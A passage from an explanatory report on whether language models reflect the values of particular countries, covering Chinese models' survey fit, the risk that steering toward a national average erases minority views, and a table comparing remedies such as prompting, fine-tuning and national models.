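The Chinese models matched Chinese people less well than they matched some other populations. Qwen3-4B had its largest error on Chinese people, and the DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States whatever the prompt. Barkin nevertheless reports research in which Chinese models recommended silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, while Western models recommended a direct conversation in private. The two findings are compatible, because a model can give advice that fits Chinese manners without matching how Chinese people answer a survey.

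### What minorities gain or lose

Bringing a model closer to a country's average can take it further from some of the people who live there. Suppose 90% of a country's people rate the acceptability of divorce at 2 out of 10 and the other 10% rate it at 8, for an average of 2.6. A model answers 8 by default and 2.6 when the prompt names the country. A study would record this as complete success because the model's distance from the average has fallen from 5.4 to zero, but its distance from the minority has risen from zero to 5.4. GPT-4o's large improvement for Jordan could hide a similar loss for Jordanians whose values are close to the model's default.

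The same can happen with fine-tuning. The five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards, with four of the five Chinese groups over 65. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the error rose from about 0.13 to 0.44. The average error across all the groups outside the training data hardly changed, so only a separate check of each group revealed the larger errors.

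| Remedy | Cost | Evidence on values | Effect on minorities inside the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the local language | Almost none | Mixed: a modest improvement in some studies, none in others | May help those with their own language, if the model knows it well; does nothing specific for those who share the majority's |
| Naming the country | One sentence; optimising it takes survey data and many test runs | The broadest, with clear average gains across 107 countries, but mostly from ten questions | Aims at the national average and can erase views that differ from it |
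| Fine-tuning on local data | Local data and some computing power | Gains for some groups and losses for others | Can serve a minority that has enough data of its own, but can harm groups nobody checks |
| A national or regional model | Often large amounts of text, labour and computing power | One weak positive sign for Bielik; Chinese models often no closer to Chinese respondents | Depends on whose text, judgements and rules the developer includes |

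If a model has been steered towards a population by the language of the prompt or by naming a country, a user can undo this by switching languages or describing their own views in the next message, unless the company has fixed the country in an instruction that users cannot change. Someone whose views differ from the national average has much less control over a model whose training favours that average.
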